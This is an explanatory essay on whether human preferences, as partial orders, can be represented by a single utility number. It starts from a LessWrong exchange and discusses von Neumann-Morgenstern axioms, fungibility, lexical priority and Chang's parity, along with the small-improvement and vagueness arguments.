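# Non-fungible preferences and the cost of reducing them to a single utility number

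## The argument and the terms it uses

A utility function assigns one number to each option a person might choose, with higher numbers for the options the person prefers. Economists use utility functions to describe what buyers want, game theorists use them to work out what rivals will do, and public agencies use similar scores to weigh a safety rule against its cost. Any two numbers can be compared, so a utility function ranks every pair of options, but people often don't. Someone may prefer one job to another and still have no ranking between either job and a year at home with a small child. Critics of the single number hold that it misdescribes what people want, most seriously where lives depend on the description. Defenders answer that anyone who has to choose ends up ranking the options, and does better to rank them openly and consistently.

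Most economists once took utility to be a quantity of pleasure, and explained choices by the wish for more of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto broke with this view in 1909. He argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should keep to comparisons of more and less. Preference then became the basic notion, and utility a way of representing preferences. On the modern view, when a woman prefers tea to coffee, an economist gives tea a higher number to represent her preference, not to explain it. If she neither prefers one to the other nor holds them equal, an economist who gives them numbers adds a comparison she has not made.

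### The exchange on LessWrong

A short version of the critics' argument comes from a comment thread on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. The thread follows SilasBarta's post *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* (30 August 2010), which describes a traveller dying in a desert. A perfect predictor will rescue the traveller only if the traveller is going to pay one cent afterwards. SilasBarta suggested that natural selection has favoured minds that pay in such cases, and that people experience this disposition as morality.

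A commenter with the username pjeby objected to the talk of utility functions. He wrote that people mostly act to keep certain things they perceive, such as their own feelings, within their own tolerances, and do not maximise anything. A second commenter, Perplexed, defended the textbook theory. He pointed out that standard game theory often assumes that every player maximises a single utility and that all players know this, which can be called the economic-games assumption. pjeby later replied that, where lives are at stake, anyone who represents human preferences mathematically by turning a partial order into a total order throws away valuable information.

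His model for this was predicate dispatch, a programming technique in which a program holds many rules, each with a condition, and applies the most specific rule whose condition is met. Suppose a shop has one rule for customers over 65 and another for customers abroad. A rule for customers over 65 who live abroad would take precedence over both, because its condition implies each of theirs. Without that third rule, a 70-year-old customer abroad meets both conditions, and neither implies the other, so the program has no basis for choosing between the rules. A programmer who sees the clash learns that somebody forgot a rule or that the situation is new. If the programmer had given every rule a priority number, the program would have applied the rule with the higher number, and nobody would have noticed the clash.

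According to pjeby, human preferences work in much the same way. In his view, people settle clear cases automatically, but when preferences conflict, they think consciously about how to satisfy both or reach a compromise. He feared that reducing preferences to a single utility number would lose the information about which cases involve conflicts.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

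1. People value things non-fungibly, so their preferences form only a partial order.
2. A single utility number turns that partial order into a total order, and so discards information about which rankings people actually hold.
3. The loss matters when lives depend on the model.

Therefore the economic-games assumption suits toy problems only.

A thing is fungible when another of equal worth can replace it without loss, as with a banknote. For most owners, a wedding ring is not fungible. The "so" in the opening premise marks an inference that needs support, since a person might treasure a ring as irreplaceable and still know exactly how it ranks against everything else she owns. The conclusion is also broader than the premises, which concern models on which lives depend. pjeby dismissed the assumption for real-world problems in general, presumably including those where no lives are at stake,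 such as a price war between two supermarkets.

### Preferences, orders and numbers

Maria has three options for Saturday evening: a front-row seat at a concert, a back-row seat at the same concert, and dinner with her brother, who is in town for one night. She prefers the front row to the back row. She doesn't consider the dinner better than, worse than, or equal to either seat.

A preference, in the sense the theory needs, is one person's comparative evaluation of two options. Logicians write A ≻ B for "A is preferred to B" and A ∼ B for indifference, which means holding A and B equal, so that any small improvement to one makes it preferred. They write A ≽ B when either of these holds. Two conditions on preferences then do most of the work:

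- Completeness: for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Maria's preferences are transitive and incomplete. They form a partial order, a consistent ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. A total order is a consistent ranking that ranks every pair.

Maria's only ranking puts the front row above the back row, and five total orders agree with it. The dinner can come above both seats, between them or below both, or it can tie with either seat. A utility function must represent one of these orders. If the front row gets 3, the dinner 2 and the back row 1, the model implies that Maria prefers a good seat to her brother's company and her brother's company to a bad seat, but she holds neither preference. A tie would also misrepresent her preferences. If the dinner tied with the back row, the front row would have to rank above the dinner, and Maria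 does not think it does.

Her partial order is still of some use. If she is offered all three options, she can rule out the back row because the front row is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that a person who prefers one object to four others need not rank those four among themselves. A missing ranking causes trouble only when it is between options the person has not ruled out.

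Gaps are also different from cycles, which violate transitivity. In the encyclopedia's example of a cycle, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap she favours. She starts with A, trades it for C, trades C for B and B for A, and ends up with A again, having paid thirty cents. Economists call such a series of trades a money pump. When someone in the LessWrong thread asked pjeby whether he welcomed money pumps, he replied that a partial order is not a cyclical one. He was right by definition, but whether a person with gaps can still trade herself into a loss is contested.

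A person's preferences may have a gap for different reasons. She may not have thought about the choice, or may lack some fact, in which case reflection would fill the gap in exactly one way. The gap may be open, meaning that she could fill it in several ways and her present preferences don't determine which. Or no amount of thought would help, because the advantages on each side cannot be measured on a common scale. The encyclopedia's examples of this last kind are the choice between the death of two acquaintances and the death of one friend, and the choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

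### What von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms deliver

The numbers 3, 2 and 1 show only an order; 300, 20 and 1 would describe the same ranking. To handle risk, a theorist needs numbers whose differences also mean something. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to get such numbers. In the usual modern statement, their result rests on four axioms about a person's preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any set of outcomes, each with a probability. Two of the axioms are completeness and transitivity. The other two are easiest to see with Tom, who ranks the front row above dinner and dinner above the back row.

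Continuity means that for some probability p, Tom is indifferent between dinner for certain and a lottery that gives him the front row with probability p and the back row otherwise. Independence means that if Tom prefers one option to another, he also prefers a lottery containing the better option to an otherwise identical lottery containing the worse one. For example, if he prefers the front row to dinner, then he prefers a coin toss between the front row and a free book to a coin toss between dinner and the same book.

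Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if some function u gives a number to each outcome such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the possible outcomes and p₁ to pₙ their probabilities. If Tom's utility is 1 for the front row and 0 for the back row, and he is indifferent at p = 0.7, then his utility for dinner is 0.7. He would therefore give up the dinner for an 80 per cent chance of the front row. The choice of 0 and 1 as end points is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Tom's 0.7 summarises the risks he would take and does not measure pleasure.

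No value of p makes Maria indifferent between the dinner and a lottery over the two seats. If she were indifferent at some p below 1, she would have to prefer the front row to the dinner, because she prefers the front row for certain to that lottery. By her own account, she doesn't prefer the front row to the dinner. At p = 1 the lottery is the front row itself, which she does not rank against the dinner.

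The theorem cannot by itself answer pjeby's complaint that the axioms take fungible value for granted. More exactly, completeness is one of the axioms, so the proof assumes that a person can compare any two options. A participant in the thread under *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* pointed out that the theorem is mathematics about any set that satisfies certain axioms, and that von Neumann and Morgenstern did not try to show that human preferences form such a set. Perplexed had defined utility as whatever a person's decision-making maximises, and the same participant objected that defining something this way does not guarantee that anything fits the definition. A defender of the single number needs another argument to show that people's preferences are in fact complete, or that they ought to be.

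### Predicting, advising and deciding

Those are different claims because people may use a model of preferences to predict what others will do, to advise them, or to decide on their behalf. Some of the heated argument in the LessWrong thread came from confusing these uses. One participant accused pjeby of confusing description with prescription, and Perplexed then took part of the blame for it.

A model is better for prediction if it forecasts more of people's choices. A bare partial order does poorly by this standard. An observer who knows Maria's ranking can predict that she won't take the back row when the front row is available, but can't predict whether she will choose the concert or the dinner, and she will still do something on Saturday evening. Perplexed raised the same difficulty with pjeby's tolerances, asking what a person does when several options keep everything within tolerance,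 or when none does.

Walasek and Brown (2023) propose that people compare options only with reference to some particular value, which may depend on their goals, motives or current state. Maria's dinner might then rank high on a lonely evening and low on a restless one. Without a common scale of value, they argue, theorists must turn to models that use ranks and simple rules of thumb, which differ radically from conventional utility models. If they are right, a single utility predicts people's choices badly, but a partial order may not predict them well either.

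An adviser can use a model that predicts badly. People often persist with a failing plan because of the effort they have already put into it, which economists call the sunk-cost fallacy. *Decision Theory FAQ*, a primer, uses this error to distinguish three kinds of theory. A descriptive theory has to include the error, a normative theory leaves it out, and a prescriptive theory offers a remedy, in this case some basic training in microeconomics. Perplexed left the description of human error to psychologists such as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, and wanted a theory of how people ought to choose. By that standard, a ranking leaves a person "better modelled" if, roughly, she would accept it as her own after thinking it over. A number for Maria's dinner therefore helps her if the gap in her ranking comes from haste, but is made up if the gap would remain after she had thought about it.

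Agencies that set safety standards, hospitals with one ventilator and two patients, and programs that act without supervision need an action in every case, even where the ranking has gaps, and the people affected may have no say at the time. Accuracy alone cannot settle which model is better for this job, because somebody has to fill the gaps, and it matters who does so, on what authority, and whether anyone can see that it happened. pjeby's warning that autonomous systems built to maximise utility would fail in unexpected ways applies most strongly here. A program with a partial order could refer a case like Maria's to a person, while one that assigns a number to everything has no occasion to stop and ask, though a patient may not have time to wait for the referral.

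The argument moves between description and prescription. Its claim about gaps in preferences describes people as they are, while its claim about lives concerns decisions made for them. pjeby did not object to this, arguing that the two are inseparable because the human mind is both what the model describes and what has to do the computing. That seems too quick, since a defender of the single utility number could accept every finding about gaps in people's preferences and still want a hospital to work from a complete ranking. To rule this out, the critic must also assume that whoever decides for others should follow the preferences those people actually have, including the gaps.

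### The main objections

The main objection to the premise that preferences form only a partial order is that the gaps may be superficial, and that a person who learned more or thought longer would find a complete ranking. One participant argued that using a single number need not discard anything before the moment of choice, since the decision-maker can keep the richer ranking until then. Another added that a utility function can reproduce the behaviour of any computable agent. Defenders answer the premise about lives by claiming that nobody can choose consistently without comparing the options on one scale, so a person who refused to use a number could not be consistent. Perplexed defended the economic-games assumption by arguing that people try hardest to be rational when a decision is important, so utility maximisation would be most accurate in the cases where pjeby thought it failed.

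## How fungibility differs from measurability and comparability

To judge pjeby's inference from non-fungible value to a partial order, we have to keep three questions apart: whether a thing is fungible, meaning replaceable without loss; whether two things are commensurable, meaning they share a unit for measuring how much better one is than the other; and whether a person can rank the two at all. Philosophers have often used one word for all of these. In her encyclopedia entry *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) finds six different ideas under the label "incommensurable", including that a gain in one value cannot make up for a loss in another, that two values lack a common unit, and that nobody can compare two items.

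### Five cases

Money is fungible, measurable and comparable. Someone who lends a friend a £20 note does not mind getting back two tens, its value can be measured in pounds, and £20 is better than £10. Because money is so familiar, people can easily assume that these three properties always occur together.

A wedding ring can be comparable with money and have a measurable value without being fungible. A widow refuses to swap her ring for an identical one from the same jeweller, so for her it is not fungible. Suppose she would still sell it for £40,000, but no less. She has then ranked the ring against every sum of money and put a figure on its value. After the sale she would still miss the ring, even though she thought the price worth taking. "Without loss", in the definition of fungibility, means that the owner has nothing left to regret, which is a stricter condition than being no worse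 off overall.

Two neighbours agree that one will mend the other's roof in return for an old rowing boat. Neither has a cash price in mind or could say how much better off the swap leaves him, but each agrees because he prefers what he gets to what he gives. Chang points out that people can rank things, as in a list of priorities, without a unit for the distances between them. She adds that Aristotle denied that money could measure every value but suggested that a stipulated currency might do well enough for practical purposes. If a tax inspector valued the boat at £600, the neighbours could record the swap in pounds, but they would know no more about what the boat was worth to either of them.

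In another of Chang's examples, someone is offered a thrilling job in a city far from her friends. If exciting work cannot replace close friendship, she loses something either way. She may still have no doubt about which to choose. Chang allows that a person can lose some value whatever she does, even when one option is better all things considered.

The most important case for public decisions is that of two strangers' lives, since lives seem as irreplaceable as anything can be, yet people count them. Chang observes in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 1997 essay collection, that saving four lives is twice as good as saving two with respect to the number of lives saved. Many philosophers suspect that anyone who counts lives this way has stopped seeing people as individuals.

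### Weighing people against one another

Utilitarians hold that an act is right if it produces at least as much value as any alternative, and traditional utilitarians measure value by happiness alone. John Rawls objected that utilitarianism does not take the distinction between persons seriously. Peter Singer described the view as treating sentient beings like containers of something valuable, where breaking one does not matter if its contents can be moved to another without spilling.

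In *Value Receptacles*, Richard Yetter Chappell (2015) argues that a utilitarian can weigh people against one another without seeing them as fungible. He imagines Connie, who has enough antivenom to save only one of two poison victims. Total happiness will be the same whichever she saves, and as they plead with her she feels no more conflict than she would in choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell agrees with critics of utilitarianism that Connie is making a deep moral mistake.

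Chappell's diagnosis starts from money, which people want only for what it gets them, so they do not care about particular notes. Similarly, a thirsty person does not care which of two identical glasses of water she drinks. Chappell concludes that people want interchangeable things as means to something else. The only thing Connie wants for its own sake is the largest total of happiness, and to her the two victims are means to it. He calls her view token-monistic utilitarianism, because it recognises only one thing as having final value, meaning value for its own sake. He proposes token-pluralistic utilitarianism instead, in which each person's happiness is a separate final value with equal weight.

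Someone who can save either a great painting or an equally great sculpture from a fire will lose a work of art whichever she chooses. If she were choosing between two equally good ways to save the same painting, she would lose nothing by picking one. Chappell thinks a rescuer with one dose of antivenom should feel as torn as she would between the painting and the sculpture, because she has a separate and equally strong reason to save each victim. A benefit to one person may outweigh a smaller harm to another, but it does not cancel it. An investor who puts in $5 and gets back $10 has nothing to regret about the $5, whereas a doctor who lets one patient suffer to spare another something worse has reason to regret the first patient's suffering for that patient's sake.

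Chappell calls Connie's attitude indifference and the better attitude ambivalence. A torn rescuer can still be indifferent in the economists' sense, since she may value the two options equally. Chappell grants this when he says he might be torn between two equal values and still let the slightest inducement decide. A utility function would then give Connie and the torn rescuer the same numbers. Critics of the single number are right that it omits something important about the torn rescuer, namely her reasons and her regret, but her ranking is still complete. Chappell adds that a utilitarian may instead leave two lives unranked, but he thinks nobody has to do so to respect the people involved.

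The philosopher Seth Lazar called the token-monist a straw man. He argued, as quoted in Chappell's *Constitutive Instrumentality* (2018), that total well-being just is everyone's well-being taken together, so anyone who values the total for its own sake must value each person's share that way too. An example in *Value Receptacles* suggests an answer. A person does not care which foot gets a massage if both would feel equally pleasant, because she wants the pleasure in either foot only as a contribution to her total pleasure. It is therefore possible to value a whole for its own sake and its parts only as contributions to it. Real utilitarians may never have felt this way about people, in which case Chappell has defended them against a charge that few of them deserved.

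Chappell has more trouble with people the utilitarian has never heard of. She cannot want the good of a particular stranger if she cannot think of him as an individual, so for most of humanity she has only a general wish for people's welfare. Chappell regards this wish as a placeholder for the separate concern she would have for each person if she knew more. That seems reasonable for people who exist, but merely possible people have no identity to learn. He concedes that concern for them must be in a sense impersonal, though he thinks she can still have a distinct wish for each possible child. A safety regulator rarely knows whose lives a rule will save, so most official concern for lives is at best a placeholder.

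A critic may reply that separate concern for each person changes how a utilitarian feels but not what she does. Nebel (2021) writes in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* that classical utilitarians believe morality can require ending a worthwhile life to create another. Chappell answers that death is bad in its own right because it thwarts a person's plans and projects. If it is bad enough, a slightly happier substitute does not make up for it. This answer changes the numbers assigned to outcomes, which may remove the offensive verdict but leaves the ranking as complete as before.

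### Keeping particular things

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen extended the concern for particulars from people to things. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defended a bias towards keeping what is valuable even when something more valuable could replace it. He argued that people may value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its relation to them, as the widow values her ring. In both cases, they care about more than the amount of value in it. In a passage that Nebel quotes, Cohen says that anyone who happily gives up a fine statue for a slightly better one has treated the old statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value".

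Nebel doubts that valuing a thing for its own sake is enough to make it irreplaceable. Suppose a collector loses one of Princess Diana's dresses while getting another that is valuable in the same way and to the same degree. Nebel says it is not obvious that she has more to regret than if she had valued the dresses only as means. Similarly, no one has a reason to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a better one could take its place. A critic therefore can't show that people value something non-fungibly just by showing that they value it for its own sake.

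Cohen's bias was not absolute, which matters for ranking. In a review of a book that includes the essay, Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, writes the bias as an extra amount of value, Δ(x), that an existing thing x has as a particular. Replacing x with y is then worthwhile only if

y − x > Δ(x)

Suppose a statue is worth 100 and its Δ is 20. The owner should refuse a replacement worth 110, which is only 10 more, and accept one worth 130, which is 30 more. As Bader observes, she can do this only if she can measure the old statue's particular value against the new one's other merits. So a person can be biased towards keeping particular things and still rank them against replacements and measure both in a common unit.

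Bader instead objects that the owner's ranking changes once she has acted, although she can rank everything at each moment. If she wrongly accepts the statue worth 110, that statue exists too and presumably gets an extra 20 of its own. Before the exchange she would have counted a loss of 120 against a gain of 110, but afterwards she counts a loss of 120 against a gain of 130. Bader thinks it more promising to say that existing things have a status people must respect than to add to their value.

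A critic could still look for a gap in the size of the bias, which Cohen declined to specify. The blog post *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007) quotes a preliminary remark in which he asked readers not to expect him to say how far people should honour his conservative truth when it conflicts with other truths. Most owners of wedding rings could not give a figure either. If there is no fact about how much extra a ring is worth to its owner, she will be unable to rank some offers against keeping it. But another owner may treasure her ring just as much and have a figure for its extra worth.

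Elizabeth Anderson's account of value is closer to the one Bader recommends. Chang describes her as holding that goods such as friendship have a status, while other goods have only a weight. A parent's love for a child differs in kind from her liking for a beach holiday, but the two attitudes should differ only in degree if one unit measured the value of both. Anderson infers that comparing goods of different status is a mistake. On her view, someone who has to choose between a friendship and her mother's life should ask what her obligations are, not which is worth more.

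Chang finds Anderson persuasive about status but denies that comparison requires weights. The two neighbours, for example, ranked a boat against a roof without using any. She also considers why it is offensive to put a price on a friend. Joseph Raz had argued that part of being a friend is judging that friendship cannot be compared with money. Chang notices that the comparison seems to sully the friendship but not the money. She takes this as a sign that friendship is worth more, or "emphatically" better, which it could not be if the two were incomparable.

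That is convincing for a friend and a dollar, but it does not settle the choice between a friend and a vocation, where neither is emphatically better. Anderson could also say that obligations lead a person to choose without comparing the options' worth. If obligation settled every such case, an economist could record the choices as a complete ranking, but Anderson would object to treating it as a list of what the person values more.

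### Refusing every price

Some people say they would not give up a life for any sum of money. James Griffin distinguished two relations between values that would explain this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* quotes his definitions. One value trumps another if any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other. Two values are discontinuous if, for example, enough of one outranks any amount of the other. Chang illustrates both relations with using one's limbs and eating chocolate. If the use of limbs trumps chocolate, no amount of chocolate makes up for losing the use of a little finger. If the two are only discontinuous, a vast amount might make up for the finger, but no amount would make up for a loss above some threshold, which she suggests might be the big toe.

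Trumping gives a ranking with lexical priority, in which any gain in one value outweighs every gain in another. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and use later letters only to order words that start alike. An official might rank safety plans by the lives they save and use the money they save only to break ties. She has no exchange rate between lives and money, because she never trades one for the other. But she can still compare any two plans, because either one saves more lives, or they tie on lives and one saves more money, or they tie on both.

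She can even have a utility function. If a plan saves L lives and M million pounds, let

u = L + M/(M + 1)

The fraction grows with M but never reaches 1, so no amount of money adds as much as one life. A plan that saves three lives and no money scores 3, while a plan that saves two lives and £999 million scores 2.999. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trumping and discontinuity are likewise compatible with measuring both values on a precise scale. The formula works because lives come in whole numbers. If the favoured value can vary continuously, some lexical rankings cannot be represented by any utility function.

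It also works only for outcomes that are certain. If the official used it to calculate expected utilities, saving £1 million would count for half a life, and she would accept a 40 per cent chance of a death to get it. To keep lives first under risk, she would have to compare expected lives before she looked at money. She would then violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, because she would take the £1 million if it carried no chance of a death and refuse it if it carried any, so no probability would make her indifferent. Maria violated the same axiom, but only because she could not rank her dinner against the lotteries, whereas the official can rank every lottery against every other. Few people follow so strict a rule, since anyone who drives across town for cheaper petrol accepts a small risk of death to save money.

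### A complete ranking with irreplaceable children

Leila has two children, Ana and Ben, and may have more. Let a be 1 if Ana lives and 0 if she dies, let b do the same for Ben, and let n be the number of children born later. Suppose that Leila's preferences fit this function:

u = 10a + 10b + 8n/(n + 1)

Leila's utility function has separate terms for Ana and Ben. Later children also add value, but less than 8 in total, so they can't make up for the 10 she loses if Ana dies. A parent who cares only about how many living children he has would instead count 10 for each.

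| Outcome | Leila | The parent who counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben live | 20 | 20 |
| Ana and Ben live, one more child is born | 24 | 30 |
| Ana dies | 10 | 10 |
| Ben dies | 10 | 10 |
| Ana dies, one more child is born | 14 | 20 |
| Ana dies, three more children are born | 16 | 40 |

The parent who counts children would accept a new baby as a full replacement for Ana, and would rather lose her and have three more children than keep the family as it is. Leila would refuse both exchanges. Yet each function gives every outcome a number, so both parents have complete rankings. Their disagreement about replacement appears in how they order the outcomes.

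Leila's function applies to whole outcomes, including who is alive in them. It assigns 10 both to the outcome in which Ana dies and to the one in which Ben dies, but Leila would mourn a different child in each. Bader's difficulty returns once a third child is born, because Leila will presumably love that child as she loves Ana and Ben, and the function will need another full term.

Leila's tie at 10 implies that she should save Ana if doing so would also save the family car. Many parents would say that a car cannot settle such a choice. For them the two rescues are an unranked pair, and no single utility function can represent their preferences. But Leila also loves her children as particular people, and her ranking is complete. So valuing things non-fungibly does not by itself make someone's preferences only a partial order. pjeby's first premise needs separate support, either evidence that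 people have pairs of options they do not rank or an argument that some options have no ranking.

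## Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

The best-known argument that some options have no ranking uses an example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist and neither career seems better. If the law firm adds $1,000 a year to its offer, the legal career improves a little but still doesn't seem better than the musical one. If the two careers had been equally good, the extra money would have made the legal career better. So neither career was better, and they were not equal either.

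### The small-improvement argument

Chang (2002) calls this the small-improvement argument in *The Possibility of Parity*. L stands for the legal career, L+ for the same career with the rise, and M for the musical career.

1. L is neither better nor worse than M.
2. L+ is better than L.
3. L+ is not better than M.

Therefore L and M are not equally good.

Anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other, so if L and M were equally good, L+ would be better than M, which contradicts premise 3. All the comparisons must concern the same thing, in this case how good each option is as a career. Otherwise someone could accept premise 2 because L+ pays more than L and premise 3 because L+ is no more fulfilling than M, and it would not follow that L and M are not equally good.

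Few people would deny that a pay rise improves a job. It is easier to doubt that neither career is better to begin with, or that the rise doesn't make the legal career better than the musical one. Both claims depend on how different the careers are. An extra $1,000 would settle a choice between identical posts at two law firms, but it is one small consideration among many in a choice between law and music.

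Raz turned the pattern into a test, which Andersson and Herlitz quote in *Value Incommensurability* as his "mark of incommensurability". Two options pass the test if neither is better than the other and there is, or could be, a third option that is better than one of them but not better than the other. The third option only has to be possible, so the test works even if nobody offers the clarinettist a rise or could afford one.

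Raz's argument is about value, but the earliest versions were about preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at the idea in 1954, R. Duncan Luce presented a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. The preference version replaces "better than" with "preferred to". Maria's Saturday evening is an example. The back row corresponds to the legal career, the front row to the improved legal career, and dinner with her brother to the musical career.

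If the argument's premises are true, the two careers aren't equally good. The argument doesn't explain how they do compare, and some explanations imply that the premises aren't true.

### A ranking nobody knows

A student of twenty can't know how she will feel about contracts or orchestras at fifty. One career may well be better for her. Suppose it is better by the equivalent of $30,000 a year, but she can't tell which career that is. An extra $1,000 for the lawyer would then leave her as unsure as before. On this view, the careers have an ordinary ranking, and she has mistaken not knowing which is better for neither being better.

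Chang answers with a case where ignorance seems impossible. You taste a sharp, pungent coffee and a soothing, fragrant jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. You have tasted the drinks, and nobody is a better authority on how they taste to you, so it is hard to see what fact you could be missing. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested that your memory of the coffee may have faded by the time you try the tea, as had happened to him with whiskeys. Chang replies that the example works as well with two dresses hanging side by side.

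Someone who believes in hidden rankings could concede that drinks and dresses have none but maintain that careers do, since people plainly make mistakes about careers. For these cases Chang imagines a philosophy department choosing between two candidates, Aye and Bea, on the talent shown in their writing so far. The committee reads everything, consults widely, and concludes that neither has shown more talent. Chang says its members have positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence that one candidate is ahead. If such judgements are common, anyone who thinks they are all mistaken should explain why careful people keep making the same mistake. But the student choosing a career has to forecast her own life, so her judgement that neither career is better deserves less trust than the committee's.

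Another version of Chang's argument does not rely on anyone's judgement about a particular pair. It starts with a legal career that is clearly worse than the musical one, and raises its salary a dollar at a time until it is clearly better. If no single dollar can take the legal career from worse to better, then at some salary it must be neither. It cannot be equal to the musical career at that salary either, because then fifty cents less would make it worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a single dollar would take it from worse to better.

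Anyone who believes in hidden rankings has to reject the assumption and say that one particular dollar does make the difference, though nobody could find out which. That is hard to believe, but some philosophers have similarly held that the loss of one particular hair makes a man bald, though nobody could find out which hair it is.

### No comparison at all

Raz concluded that the two careers are incomparable. In his view, once we know that neither is better and they are not equal, there is nothing more to say about how they compare. The argument for incomparability is that people value very different goods, such as pay, company, mastery of an instrument and service to clients. Andersson and Herlitz think the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims that we can always rank such goods against one another.

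The clearest examples are ones where weighing is impossible. Many economists from the 1930s onwards held that nobody could compare one person's well-being with another's. They could still use the Pareto rule, which counts a change as an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Chang uses this rule to compare states of affairs. Suppose that in state A you score 10 and I score 9, while in state B you score 9 and I score 10. Each state is better for one of us, so the rule ranks neither above the other. If my score in A rises to 9.5, A has improved, but the rule still doesn't rank it above B. This is the small-improvement pattern, and here it comes from a rule that includes no way to trade your well-being against mine.

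People do compare different kinds of careers, sometimes easily. A lawyer who loses every case and hates every day has a worse career than a celebrated clarinettist. If a difference in kind were enough to prevent comparison, this comparison would be impossible. A defender of incomparability therefore has to explain why a successful lawyer's career cannot be compared with the clarinettist's when the failed lawyer's can.

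### Parity

Chang thinks no such explanation is available, because the options remain comparable. Someone who knew only the relations "better" and "worse" would wrongly call two equally good things incomparable, because he had overlooked equality. Chang suspects that people who infer "incomparable" from "neither better, worse nor equal" have also overlooked a relation, which she calls parity. She says that two things on a par are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal.

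Chang's main argument concerns creativity. She supposes that Mozart and Michelangelo pass Raz's test, so that neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors descending from Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, down to a dreadful one she names Talentlessi. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang claims that a small change in a single respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, Mozart is also comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, with the next one up, and eventually with Michelangelo. Since Mozart is not more creative than Michelangelo, less creative or equally creative, a fourth relation must hold between them.

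Chang admits that small changes sometimes end comparability. Under the Pareto rule, a state where we both score 10 is better than state A, but if your score falls by one, the two states become incomparable. She limits her claim to cases where people can balance one consideration against another, and where the chain of small changes doesn't bring in a new consideration partway. Her example of a chain that might do so is a lawyer's salary rising in small steps from $82,000 to $515,600. At some point the lawyer joins the very rich, which may matter in a way that no earlier raise did.

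The argument has the same form as the sorites paradox. A million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, so a single grain should be a heap too. No step seems to cross the line because "heap" has no sharp boundary, and perhaps "comparable" has none either. Chang replies that things are either comparable or not, with no degrees in between, though she is not certain that this settles the matter. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that her defence overlooks another way in which the chain could be a sorites, which would explain why each step seems plausible. He doubts that any argument of this type can establish parity.

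Chang describes parity as a difference in value that has a size but favours neither side, like the 345 air miles between London and Glasgow. In *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, Carlson (2007) finds the analogy flawed because one item can have more value than another, but London doesn't have more distance than Glasgow. Carlson says that if the difference is one of kind rather than amount, it is hard to tell parity from incomparability.

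Carlson offers a repair that defines parity using only the relation "better than". On his definition, the legal and musical careers would be on a par if, for example, some third career were better than the legal one but not better than the musical one, and any career better than the third were also better than the musical one. This gives parity some content, because two things on a par must be close enough in value that a large enough improvement would make one better than the other, as with the failed lawyer and the clarinettist. The definition doesn't prove that any two things are on a par, and Carlson doesn't claim that it does.

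### Vagueness

Philosophers who explain the careers by vagueness need no new relation. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not help, because the word "bald" has no exact cut-off. Perhaps "a better career" is vague in the same way. A small calculation shows how this could produce Raz's pattern. Score each career for pay and for fulfilment:

| Career | Pay | Fulfilment |
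|---|---|---|
| Legal (L) | 6 | 4 |
| Legal with the rise (L+) | 6.2 | 4 |
| Musical (M) | 4 | 6 |

If pay has weight w and fulfilment has weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are

L = 4 + 2w, L+ = 4 + 2.2w, M = 6 − 2w

So L beats M when w is above 0.5, and L+ beats M when w is above about 0.48. Suppose that any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is consistent with the meaning of "a good career" and that no single weight is correct. Then L+ is better than L on every weighting, but each legal career is better than the musical one on some weightings and worse on others. If the legal score for pay rose above 7, the legal career would be better than the musical one on every weighting in that range.

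On this account, it is neither true nor false that L is better than M. That undermines the small-improvement argument, which requires that claim to be false. *The small improvement argument* (2008), a paper in *Synthese*, similarly objects that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from the indeterminacy that vague comparisons may produce. Explaining the case by vagueness also assumes less than positing a fourth relation of value, because everybody already accepts that words are vague.

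John Broome goes further and argues that if "better" is vague, there are no unranked pairs. Consider again the legal career as its salary slowly rises. If "better" is vague, no exact dollar makes it better than the musical career, and for some salaries it is indeterminate whether it is better. Suppose that for some lower salaries the two careers are unranked, so that it is false that either is better. Just above those salaries there will be one at which it is still false that the musical career is better, but indeterminate whether the legal one is. Broome's collapsing principle says that if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. By this principle the legal career is better at that salary, which contradicts the claim that this is indeterminate. Vague boundaries and unranked pairs therefore can't exist together, and Broome rejects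 the unranked pairs.

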